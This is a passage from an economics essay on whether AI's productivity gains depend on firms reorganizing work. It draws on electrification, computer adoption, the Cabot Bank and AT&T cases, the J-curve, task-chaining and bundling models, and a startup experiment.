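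But Bresnahan's account of mistakes may explain why these uses were easy. A worker who asks a chatbot for a draft reads it before sending it, and shoppers can ignore a poor suggestion on Amazon or a bad search result at the online retailer. If this explanation is right, language models should spread more slowly where a mistake goes straight to someone who can't correct it. Bick and colleagues found less use than expected in clerical jobs, which involve confidential data and compliance rules. That fits, although employers there may simply have forbidden the tools.

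Language models could also make reorganizing easier. In the retailer model, if an AI makes both the recommending and stocking decisions, managers don't need to send each other messages. The firm still has to agree to hand over both decisions, but that reorganization is perhaps quicker than teaching two departments to work together. Bresnahan told the panel that generative AI might do for company systems what the graphical interface did for the personal computer in the 1990s. He said PCs had been moderately valuable for individual work and became much more valuable once anyone could use them to reach a firm's systems.

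So the objection refutes the claim that firms must reorganize before AI is any use to them. It is weaker against the claim that the larger gains come from reorganizing, because the online retailer's experiments compared customers who got the AI with customers who didn't, inside processes that otherwise stayed the same. To measure what reorganization adds, researchers would have to compare firms that redesigned their work around the AI with firms that used the same AI without doing so.

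## What happened with electricity and computers

Economic historians can make something close to that comparison for electric motors and computers, because many firms fitted them into old ways of working long before anyone reorganized around them. The Stanford economist Paul David drew the parallel in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", to explain Robert Solow's 1987 remark, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that electricity had made just as little difference by 1900. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay that reports his figures, the light bulb was then two decades old, but only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines.

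Factories eventually gained a great deal from electricity. Their history is good evidence that the gain depended on reorganization, but much weaker evidence that it came from new tasks.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove all the machines in a factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and how leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work went in. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was running, and when a shaft broke, production stopped in the whole room.

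Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machines in 1883. Initially they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now take its power from a dam some distance away, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some firms began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors, and each department could start and stop independently. Firms that made the change typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel was at most about 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the change saved less than 1 percent of that cost.

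The larger gain came when firms put a motor on every machine and took down the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order in which the material passed through them, and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, concluded from manufacturers' reports in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. These accounts came from manufacturers who were pleased with the change, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

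*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that walls in new factories no longer had to support heavy shafts, so firms could put up light, single-storey buildings and move materials through them in a line. Few firms did so before the 1920s. The table combines David and Wright's productivity figures with the share of factory machine power that came from electric motors.

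| Period | Growth in manufacturing TFP per year | Electric share at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1909 | 0.7% | 25% |
| 1909–1919 | 0.2% | just over 50% |
| 1919–1929 | 5.3% | 78% |

In the 1910s the electric share doubled while TFP hardly grew, so adopting motors was not enough to raise productivity much. The surge came in the decade when motors on individual machines, and the layouts they allowed, became common. Productivity growth sped up that decade in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing industry groups.

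David and Wright give several reasons for the delay, and only some of them concern organization. Owners did not want to scrap old plants that still worked. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only between 1914 and 1917, and firms needed the investment boom of the 1920s to build new factories. The war and later legislation also ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, and employers began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to these changes combined with electrification, so the 5.3 percent does not measure electricity's contribution.

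Britain's experience supports this caution. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones, but British manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War.

This history fits the rival argument's third premise, that the gains could not come until firms reorganized, fairly well, but not its second, that the gains came mostly from work firms had not been doing. A textile mill with a better layout still made cloth, so if a new task is one with a new output, hardly any of the gains that Devine, David and Wright describe came from new tasks.

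David's later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), partly defends the second premise. It argues that in the early years of a technology, firms tend to use it for new or better goods and services, and official output figures miss much of their value. Gains from new work could therefore be larger than the statistics show, but their size remains uncertain, and the argument does not show that they were most of the total.

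### New tasks on the personal computer

Office computers brought many new tasks. David writes that in the 1980s firms replaced single-purpose machines, such as dedicated word processors, with personal computers running general software. Staff began to produce typeset documents and presentation graphics, enter data into new databases and write new kinds of reports. Firms also had to employ people to help staff use the equipment. Even a business letter now involved company style sheets, file servers and backups.

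Much of this work was new to the firm, and some was new to the economy. According to David, it did little to change how firms organized work or to raise the productivity of groups of workers. Between 1988 and 1996, TFP in American private business outside farming grew by 0.11 percent a year. He acknowledged that the figures missed some benefits, such as airline reservations by telephone at any hour, and that nobody had the data to say whether firms had chosen badly. Still, firms can take on many new tasks and gain little, so counting new tasks could overstate AI's economic impact.

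The firms that reorganized seem to have done better. In the best-known statistical study, published in 2002, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt examined firms' computing together with how far they had decentralized work. Later researchers cite it as evidence that firms need to invest in organization as well as equipment to use computers productively. Such data cannot easily show which came first, since a well-managed firm may both buy more computers and give its staff more authority.

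### One technology on two floors of a bank

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) illustrate this sequence in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, which draws on interviews with workers and managers at one of the 20 largest American banks, which they call Cabot Bank. In 1994 the bank introduced software that stored photographs of checks and read the amounts on them. Two departments on different floors of the same building used it.

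The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. One worker used to remove the staples from a customer's checks, type in the amounts, add them up and find any errors. Managers then split this job into several, as the equipment's vendor recommended. Some workers only removed staples and turned the checks to face the same way. Others typed amounts that the software could not read, and others traced errors on a screen. The number of workers needed per million checks fell from 67 to 53.

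Upstairs, clerks dealt with the 3 percent of checks that caused problems, such as overdrafts and requests to stop payment. Each clerk handled one type of problem, so three of them might work on the same customer's check without knowing it, and the customer could pay two fees by mistake. Managers asked the staff what should change, and the staff said one person should handle every problem on an account. The bank agreed and gave each clerk 80 hours of training.

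The managers made this change before the software was ready, which let them see the two effects separately. The department needed 650 workers to handle 65,000 problem checks a day before the reorganization, 530 after it, and 470 a year after the software arrived. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account of the study, therefore attributes about two-thirds of the gain to reorganization.

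This is unusually direct evidence that reorganization matters, but it does not fit the rival argument neatly, because the department got most of its gain without the software. Managers said that they had been too busy absorbing other banks to reorganize sooner, and the Boston Fed account suggests that they may have acted only because they expected the software to add to the savings. Some of the gains that firms attribute to AI may likewise come from changes they could have made years earlier. The split between reorganization and software also depends on which came first. If the software had come first, it would have saved clerks the time they spent searching for paper, and the reorganization would probably have accounted for less of the gain.

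The department also did not take on new work. It handled the same 65,000 checks, though customers got better service. The figures come from the bank's own records, which the researchers had no independent way to verify.

The study is a bigger problem for job forecasts based on task lists. Someone with a list of the tasks in both departments could have predicted much of what the software would take over, because those tasks followed explicit rules. But the list would not have shown that managers would make jobs narrower on one floor and broader on the other. The managers' choices partly reflected the work itself, since problems on the same account are connected, while removing staples and typing amounts are easy to separate.

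### Ninety years to replace telephone operators

Managers at the American telephone company AT&T wanted to automate the connecting of calls, a task on which almost everything else in the company depended. Operators did this by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses the company's archives to explain why automation took so long.

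AT&T had strong reasons to automate. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion connections. Large exchanges needed more operators per customer, and more skilled ones. One AT&T manager said in 1930 that if the network kept growing at the same rate, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T also had plenty of capital and made its own equipment.

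Part of the delay was technical. In tests in the early 1900s, automatic switches were no cheaper or better than operators. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, and helped callers who had the wrong number. To replace them, AT&T had to find other ways to do this work, rewire its exchanges, give customers new telephones and directories, and get regulators to approve new prices. Customers also had to learn to dial. They were used to giving an operator the name of an exchange. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers on the dial, so that callers could dial the first letters of the name.

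These changes explain much of the delay before 1919, but less of the 59 years that followed. By 1919 AT&T knew how to automate an exchange, and 60 percent of its telephones had dial service by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that converting the rest took so long mainly because automatic switching was not worth the cost in small towns, where connecting calls by hand was still simple. The full 90 years therefore overstates the time a firm needs to reorganize.

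Switching calls was an existing task, so this case also supports the third premise better than the second. But automation let the network grow beyond what operators could have handled, much as Walmart's chatbot reached suppliers its buyers had no time for. Entirely new work appeared outside the company. In a related study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that when a city's exchange automated, later generations of young women were no less likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew and included new categories. But ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

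### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization takes up working time, and official statistics count that time but usually not what it produces. As a result, measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and redesign how the firm works. In year 4 they return to production, and the new organization raises everyone's output by 10 percent.

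| Year | Goods produced | Productivity in the statistics | Productivity if reorganization counts as investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | $9 million | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $9 million | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | $11 million | 110 | 106 |

If the ten workers had spent those years building an office, the statistics would have counted the office as output. Counting the redesign too, at its cost of $1 million a year, brings output in years 2 and 3 back to $10 million, so productivity did not really fall.

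In year 4 the error goes the other way. The firm's new organization is now an asset worth $2 million, but the statistics leave it out of the firm's inputs. Suppose an ordinary asset of that value would have to earn $0.4 million a year to cover wear and a normal return. The firm's inputs are then worth $10.4 million, and dividing its output of $11 million by that gives about 1.06. True TFP has risen about 6 percent since year 1, but the statistics show a rise of 10 percent since year 1 and 22 percent since year 3.

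In his August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson writes that he and his co-authors found that for earlier technologies the first phase, when the statistics show too little, could last well over a decade, and the cumulative error could exceed 10 percent. He thinks it is too early to say where the economy is on the curve for AI.

### American productivity since 2022

Some economists think the upward part of the curve has begun. Brynjolfsson's estimate of about 2.7 percent growth in 2025 is the figure most favourable to this view.

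Syverson is more cautious. He calculates that output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If the faster growth lasted ten years, income per person would be 7 percent higher than at the earlier rate. Growth would still be slower than in earlier booms, such as 1995 to 2004, when output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year.

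He doubts that AI started the acceleration. Productivity picked up before ChatGPT existed, when investment in AI was still small and unusually many Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses after the pandemic. But AI could be contributing now.

Syverson also checked whether productivity had improved more in the sectors that use AI most, such as information and finance. He compared each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2019–2025 with its contribution in 2007–2019. Sectors with more AI improved more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. The correlation more than doubles without retail, where productivity rose sharply although few firms had adopted AI. Syverson is right to warn against simply leaving retail out, because something other than AI can produce an acceleration of this size, as it did there.

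The latest figure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, published in November 2026, shows that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is close to Syverson's average and below Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025. One year's figure can be misleading, but this one gives no sign that growth is still speeding up.

### Does the history apply to AI?

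When David compared computers to electricity in 1990, electricity had long since raised productivity, but computers had not yet raised measured productivity. The computer boom came later, so people who now cite both as precedents for AI are citing two technologies that succeeded. Looking only at successes can make a delay seem like a sign that gains will follow. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson favour the view that reorganization causes the delay, but their 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, also lists technologies that disappointed, including supersonic passenger jets and nuclear power that was supposed to be too cheap to meter. David himself wrote that firms can spend heavily on "blind alleys" and that nothing guarantees a gain.

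Some technologies also succeeded without a long wait. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly without changing much else, and that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly with no great change in medical practice. The history shows that a technology can start slowly and still bring large gains, but not that a slow start means large gains will follow.

A related weakness of the J-curve is that people can use it to explain away any poor result. If the reorganization in the example had failed, output would have returned to $10 million in year 4, but the statistics for the first three years would have been the same. Syverson writes that even persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI was having no effect. Someone who also takes fast growth as a sign that AI is working holds a theory that no productivity figure can contradict.

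The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of productivity growth, however. In the example, measured productivity fell when the ten workers left production, but it did not keep falling while they were away. For the J-curve to hide a gain of half a percentage point every year, firms would have to move another half a percent of working time into uncounted reorganization each year. After ten years that would be about 5 percent of all working time, or two hours in a 40-hour week, which researchers could detect by asking firms how their staff spend their time.

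Another objection is that AI should bring gains sooner because it needs less new equipment than electric motors did. A factory owner in 1905 had to wait for a building to wear out, whereas most office workers already have a computer that can run a chatbot. Firms can also learn from one another. David and Wright report that Japanese manufacturers, using borrowed technology, had electrified more completely than American ones by 1930. Many small Japanese workshops had no steam engines to replace and went straight from hand looms to electric ones. The earlier delays also varied. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that firms adopted electricity more widely than information technology, and that productivity slowed more in the computer era.

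This is a good reason not to expect AI to take four decades, but a weaker reason to expect no delay, because the changes at Cabot Bank and many of those at AT&T were in who did what and had little to do with the age of a building.

Fast adoption also removes one of David's explanations for weak productivity. In 1900 few factories had electric motors, which explains why the motors had little effect. Nearly half of American workers already use generative AI for their jobs, although most use it for only a few of their tasks. If use keeps spreading and productivity growth stays near 2 percent, slow adoption will not explain the weak growth, and people who rely on the comparison with electricity will have to show that firms are reorganizing.

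## Models that add job design to the task approach

Economists have recently modeled choices like those Cabot Bank's managers made when they narrowed jobs on one floor and broadened them on another. In these models, work is still a set of tasks, but the firm decides how to group the tasks into jobs and which of them AI should do together. This places the models between the exposure studies and the rival argument.

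### Chains of steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a fixed sequence of steps, which other economists call tasks. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row while the worker checks only the last result. Demirer and colleagues call such a run a chain.

Suppose an analyst prepares a weekly sales report by collecting the figures, cleaning them and writing a summary. Each step takes the analyst 10 minutes. AI can do all three, but the analyst has to check its work. Checking each step separately takes 6 minutes for the collected figures, 12 for the cleaned figures and 6 for the summary. The cleaned figures take longer because AI often cleans them wrongly and the analyst has to send them back. If AI does all three steps in one run, checking the finished summary takes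 14 minutes.

| Arrangement | Analyst's time |
|---|---|
| Analyst does everything | 30 minutes |
| AI does all three steps, analyst checks each one | 24 minutes |
| AI collects and summarizes, analyst cleans | 22 minutes |
| AI does all three steps, analyst checks the summary | 14 minutes |

Using AI for the cleaning alone takes 12 minutes instead of 10, so the analyst should keep doing it. But if AI does the cleaning as part of a chain, the analyst saves the 10 minutes of cleaning and the 6-minute check before it. The final check takes 8 minutes longer, so the net saving is 8 minutes.

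The analyst's α would be 0 under the 2023 exposure rubric, because AI does not halve the time for any single step. The rubric would not capture the gain from the chain, which more than halves the time for the whole report.

In the model, AI succeeds at step $i$ with probability $q_i$, and the worker checks one attempt after another until one is right. If checking the last step, $r$, takes $t_r$ minutes per attempt, a chain that starts at step $\ell$ takes on average

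$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell \times \dots \times q_r}$$

Checking times for the earlier steps are not included, because nobody checks those steps. A longer chain takes more time only because AI is less likely to get everything right in one attempt. The analyst would need 14 minutes if AI always collected the figures correctly and cleaned them correctly in three out of seven attempts. The analyst would then need 7/3 times as many checks as for the summary alone, and 6 × 7/3 = 14 minutes.

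This assumes that checking the last result reveals every earlier mistake. An analyst who reads only the summary may not notice that AI counted one shop's sales twice. The chain is then cheaper partly because the analyst no longer checks each step. Chains make most sense where a bad result is easy to spot. Jarred Sumner could let AI run for days on the Bun rewrite because a million existing checks would show whether the new program worked.

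The order of the steps matters too. In one of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two good steps are adjacent, AI does both in a chain and the time falls to about 24. Average exposure is the same in both cases, so it reflects neither the order of tasks nor the concentration of exposure that Hampole and colleagues measured.

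The model also implies that the cheapest arrangement of work can change suddenly as AI improves. In another example, a worker needs 14 units of time to do an easy step and a hard step by hand. The firm uses no AI until AI's success rate on the easy step reaches 50 percent. It then uses AI for that step only, and the total time falls gradually to about 10.3 units. When the success rate passes about 92 percent, the firm chains both steps, and the remaining improvement in AI cuts the time to 4 units.

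Demirer and colleagues say this helps explain the productivity J-curve. It explains a slow start followed by faster gains, but not the initial fall in measured productivity, because in the model costs never rise and the firm changes how it works instantly.

### Moving the boundaries between jobs

In what Demirer and colleagues call the short run, the firm takes its jobs and wages as given and decides only where to use AI. The analyst's chain is possible in the short run because it affects nobody else's work. But if a colleague in another department cleaned the figures, the chain would take work away from that colleague. If the firm leaves the two jobs as they are, the best it can do is 22 minutes, so the last 8 minutes of the saving depend on reorganization. This improves on exposure scores because it separates what a firm gains by adopting AI from what it gains by reorganizing.

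In the long run the firm can also move steps from one job to another. Wages then depend on the skills a job requires, and the firm pays for all of them the whole time:

$$\text{cost of a job} = \text{total skill} \times (\text{working time} + \text{hand-off time})$$

Hand-off time is the time a worker spends passing unfinished work to the next person. If hand-offs took no time, the firm would give every task to a different specialist. The paper's example is a professor wiping the board, which takes almost no skill but costs the university a professor's wage. Finding someone cheaper mid-lecture and explaining the job would cost even more.

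An earlier version of the paper gives an example of how AI can redraw jobs. The labor cost of a job is the total skill it requires multiplied by its hours. One step needs skill 2 and takes 4 hours, another needs skill 4 and takes 2 hours, and handing the work to a second person adds 5 hours to the first person's job. One person doing both steps costs 6 × 6 = 36, while two people cost 2 × 9 + 4 × 2 = 26, so the firm splits the work. If AI reduces both steps to skill 2 and 2 hours, one person costs 4 × 4 = 16 and two cost 2 × 7 + 2 × 2 = 18, so the firm merges the jobs.

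But if AI also cut the hand-off to 3 hours, two people would need only 14 hours and the firm would split the work again. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can change how work is divided into jobs without automating any of it, by reducing how much context people lose when work changes hands. A tool that briefs each nurse on the last shift might do this, yet it would score zero on a measure based on the tasks it takes over.

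### Evidence for chains

O\*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks, so Demirer and colleagues used descriptions of business processes that working groups of practitioners had written for the American Productivity & Quality Center. They also had a language model put the tasks of each O\*NET occupation in a plausible order. They then compared the sequences with the 2023 exposure labels and with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for.

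In both sets of sequences, the steps people do with AI are consecutive more often than they would be by chance. People are also more likely to use AI for a step when they use it for the steps on either side. At the same level of exposure, they use AI for fewer steps if the exposed ones are scattered. For example, supervisors of firefighters, sales engineers and history teachers each have 25 tasks in O\*NET, 32 percent of them exposed. Among these jobs, people do more of the work with Claude where the exposed tasks are closer together.

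These patterns fit the model, but the evidence for chains is still indirect. The records show which tasks people bring to Claude, but not whether they give it two at once or check the first before starting the second. Neighbouring tasks also tend to be alike, so AI may simply be good at both. The analysis controls for exposure, but only with the coarse 2023 labels.

The effects are also modest. In the earlier version, which relied on the language model's ordering of tasks, using AI for one task raised the chance of using it for the next by about 5 percentage points in comparisons within similar occupations. The average "chain" was 1.45 tasks long, so more than half contained only one task.

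### Jobs that come apart and jobs that hold together

In an example from Luis Garicano, travel agents lost the booking part of their job because it was cheap to separate from the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu build a model around the cost of separating tasks in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. A job is a weak bundle if the firm can cheaply split off the tasks AI can do, which leaves the worker with a narrower role. In a strong bundle, splitting is expensive, so AI helps with part of the work but the worker still provides the whole service.

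Accounting includes both jobs whose tasks are easy to separate and jobs whose tasks are not. Garicano writes in Silicon Continent that a 2013 study put the probability that accountants and auditors would be automated at 94 percent, but the United States now has 1.6 million of them and official projections show 5 percent growth by 2034. The same projections show a 6 percent fall for bookkeeping and accounting clerks. Recording transactions is easy to separate from other work, but signing an audit that a bank will rely on is harder to separate because the accountant is legally responsible for it.

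Tasks also stay bundled in one job when nobody can tell in advance which task will come up. A customer service firm in Hangzhou has used its own AI model for two years and still needs human agents, because a routine call can turn delicate halfway through and switching between AI and a person costs too much. In other jobs, doing one task makes a worker better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking to the patient. According to notes by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance on a talk by Garicano, radiologists are among the best-paid specialists and hospitals are hiring record numbers of them, although the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them.

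The distinction is useful but easier to apply to the past than to the future. In hindsight, booking was clearly separable, because it has gone. Unless researchers measure, before AI arrives in a job, how much is lost by separating its tasks, "strong bundle" will come to mean any job that has survived so far. AI could also weaken a bundle, for example by briefing the human agent so well that switching in the middle of a call loses nothing.

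According to Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, Garicano counts rebuilding an organization around a new technology among the jobs furthest from automation. Someone has to change the tasks, job boundaries, pay and reporting lines all at once, and people have to trust whoever does it. If this is right, better AI won't speed up reorganization much, because AI can't do that work.

### When one weak step spoils the product

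Many jobs keep several tasks together because the result is only as good as the worst-done task. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a programmer whose code partly works. Michael Kremer introduced the economic model of this idea in 1993. It is called the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The quality of the product equals the quality of every task multiplied together.

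Suppose an architect has six hours for a house plan and spends two each on the design, the costing and talking to the client. If the quality of each part equals the hours spent on it, and the plan's score is the product of the three qualities, the plan scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Now software takes over the costing and does it half as well as the architect did. The architect spends three hours on each of the other parts, and the plan scores 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. The plan improves even though the software is worse at costing than the architect. If the software does the costing as well as the architect did, the plan scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

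Gans and Goldfarb describe a "focus mechanism" through which automating one task can raise the value of the tasks a person keeps. It also makes the value of automating one task depend on which others the firm automates. They conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, exposure indices overstate how many workers AI will displace.

That conclusion depends on clients wanting better work. With software as good as the architect, the firm could also deliver the old plan, with a score of 8, in four hours instead of six. If clients are happy with the old quality and don't order more plans, the firm needs a third fewer hours, the same reduction you would get from a simple count of automated tasks.

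Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* lists six questions to ask after calculating an exposure score, including how demand responds and how much expertise the remaining tasks need. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining problems are harder, so fewer people qualify for the job, and wages can rise while employment falls.

Workers in the same occupation can also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, sorted about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 groups, then used the wages and job changes of people in a long-running American survey to estimate how good workers are at each group of tasks. In their projection, office workers who are best at processing information lose pay and leave, while colleagues who are better with customers gain. The largest gains go to people who move into office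 jobs they had avoided because they were poor at the tasks AI now does. Freund and Mann use the 2023 exposure scores to measure how much a job could change, but the scores alone don't show who will gain.

### Firms as layers of problem solvers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, models work as problems of varying difficulty rather than as a list of tasks. A person's knowledge determines how hard a problem they can solve. A firm can have two layers, with workers who try each problem first and more knowledgeable "solvers" who help with the ones the workers can't solve. The idea of a firm as a hierarchy of knowledge comes from an earlier paper by Garicano.

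Suppose each worker tries one problem a day and can solve 80 percent of problems, and each request for help takes a quarter of a solver's day. One solver can then support 1/(0.2 × 0.25) = 20 workers. If the solver can solve 95 percent of problems, the 21 people together solve 19 a day. Working separately, they would solve about 17.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which firms create from computing power. All the agents have the same knowledge. After AI, a firm can take one of five forms:

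- one person working alone;
- AI working alone;
- a human solver with human workers;
- a human solver with AI workers;
- an AI solver with human workers.

No firm uses AI in both layers, because an AI solver would know nothing that its AI workers didn't know already.

The most knowledgeable people gain most when AI can work independently. Suppose the solver in the example replaces the 20 workers with 20 AI agents that also solve 80 percent of problems. The computing power for each agent costs what the agent could earn alone, which is the value of 0.8 problems a day. The firm still solves 19 problems a day and pays the value of 16 for computing. The solver keeps the value of 3, compared with 0.95 when working alone.

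The least knowledgeable people can lose, because AI competes with them for work and the best problem solvers support AI instead of them. If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable gain most, but the economy produces less than it would if AI could also do the work itself. Ide and Talamàs think this difference explains why some studies find that AI helps weaker workers most and others find that it replaces them.

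Autor sets out the model in his March 2026 lecture slides and calls it "Formally elegant, profoundly reductive / impoverished, relevance unclear". He doesn't give his reasons there, but possible ones are that nobody in the model disagrees about what the firm should do and that one number describes everything a person or a machine knows. The rule against AI in both layers follows from this simplified view of knowledge. But in the Bun rewrite, copies of one AI model found faults in what another copy had written, although they all had the same knowledge.

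Ide and Talamàs address part of this criticism in *The Turing Valley* (2024), where knowledge has two dimensions, so a person may know more than AI about one subject and less about another. A firm can then combine the two to solve problems that neither could solve alone, such as a contract dispute that turns on both case law and statistics. But the people in the model still have no conflicts for a manager to settle, and Garicano argues that settling conflicts is much of a manager's job.

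### What the models leave out

In all of these models, the share of a job's tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to what will happen to the job. In several, part of the gain from AI comes only when firms change who does what. These results support the rival argument's first premise and a moderate form of its third.

These models give little support to the second premise, that most of the gain comes from work firms had not been doing. Demirer and colleagues state that they "hold the set of production steps fixed". The architect's three tasks stay the same, and the AI agents in Ide and Talamàs's model solve more problems of the same kind. An economist applying any of these models to Walmart's buyers would have found only cheaper ways to negotiate the contracts they already negotiated.

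An economist could apply the chain model to a new task that someone has already thought of, such as negotiating with a small supplier. They could list the steps, work out the cost of a chain, and find how reliable AI must be before that cost falls below the likely saving. This would work for tasks that firms have rejected as too expensive, but not for tasks nobody has imagined, because there would be no steps to list.

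These models also make reorganization too easy. Firms in Demirer and colleagues' model adopt the best arrangement as soon as AI is good enough, and the "long run" has no length in years, so the model can show what would trigger a reorganization but not how long it would take. The only drawback of a hand-off is the time it takes, so the model can account for the six days the wholesaler's new credit limits take to pass through three departments, but not for the sales department's power to refuse them.

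In March, Autor judged that economists know almost nothing about whether AI requires organizational change, and he wrote in his slides about management and work design more broadly, "Far too little research in this domain". Theory has since grown faster than evidence. In November, Chin, Kala and colleagues still described direct evidence on how AI changes the grouping of tasks in real projects as limited (*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, 2026).

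An early study by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork sorted the work that clients request on Upwork into more than 400 standard tasks. Compared with other postings of similar size, job postings related to AI combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI. The AI-related postings also had fixed-price budgets about 52 percent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month.

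A posting counted as AI-related if it asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Many such projects, like adding a chatbot to a shop's website, were rare before generative AI, so some unusual combinations of tasks are to be expected. Those combinations don't show that clients have regrouped the work they were already buying. Chin and colleagues also cite an earlier OpenAI report, which found that 43.5 percent of ChatGPT messages involving a particular occupation's tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's own. That suggests many people are trying tasks that are new to them, but those tasks are already listed under other occupations. The Upwork study uses the same set of about 400 tasks for every year, so it can detect a new combination of tasks but would classify a new task as one of the old ones.

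## Evidence from firms that reorganized around AI

Job postings show what clients ask freelancers to do, but not whether a firm gains more by reorganizing around AI than by using it without reorganizing. An experiment with 515 startups comes closest to testing this directly. It is also the best available test of the rival argument's fourth premise, that AI is like electricity and computers, whose larger gains came after firms reorganized.

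### Same tools, different lessons

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) report an experiment they ran in an online programme for founders at the business school INSEAD. Every startup got about $25,000 worth of AI credits and software, and weekly three-hour classes on building things with AI. The researchers chose 255 startups at random for a weekly one-hour workshop on how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. The other 260 spent that hour on standard lessons for founders, such as how to identify customers and test an idea.

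*Redesigning Workflows for AI*, by the usability researcher Nielsen, describes four of the companies that founders studied in the workshops. One, FazeShift, collects payments for other businesses. A clerk used to do this in eight steps, copying figures between a spreadsheet, accounting software, a bank's website and email. FazeShift's AI does the whole sequence and passes only the problem cases to a person. Another, Ryz Labs, has several AI tools build different versions of the same product at once, shows the best one to users, and rebuilds it while the users are still on the call.

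Kim and colleagues think that firms gain little from AI because managers don't know where to use it. Founders who look only at their current work find ways to write emails faster, but miss uses that would require changing who does what. The table shows how the startups in the workshops differed from the others by the end of the roughly ten-week programme.

| Outcome | Workshop group compared with the other startups |
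|---|---|
| AI uses found | 8.8 against 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Won paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) more likely |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for labour | No difference |

The additional uses of AI that the workshop group found were mainly in product development, strategy and running the business. The two groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales messages.

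The researchers chose the groups at random, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between firms that decided to reorganize and firms that did not. Only 1.6 percent of the startups dropped out, according to *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau's blog summary of the paper. But the outcomes in the table don't show who did what or who made the decisions. The case for reorganization therefore depends on what the workshops taught, and founders could have learned other things from them. Ranger, another of the four companies, sold software testing as a manual service before it automated the work. A founder who copied Ranger by starting to sell early could have earned more without using AI differently.

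The researchers estimated that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26 percent, assuming that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of AI uses. If the workshops also taught founders to sell better, the estimate overstates AI's effect on revenue.

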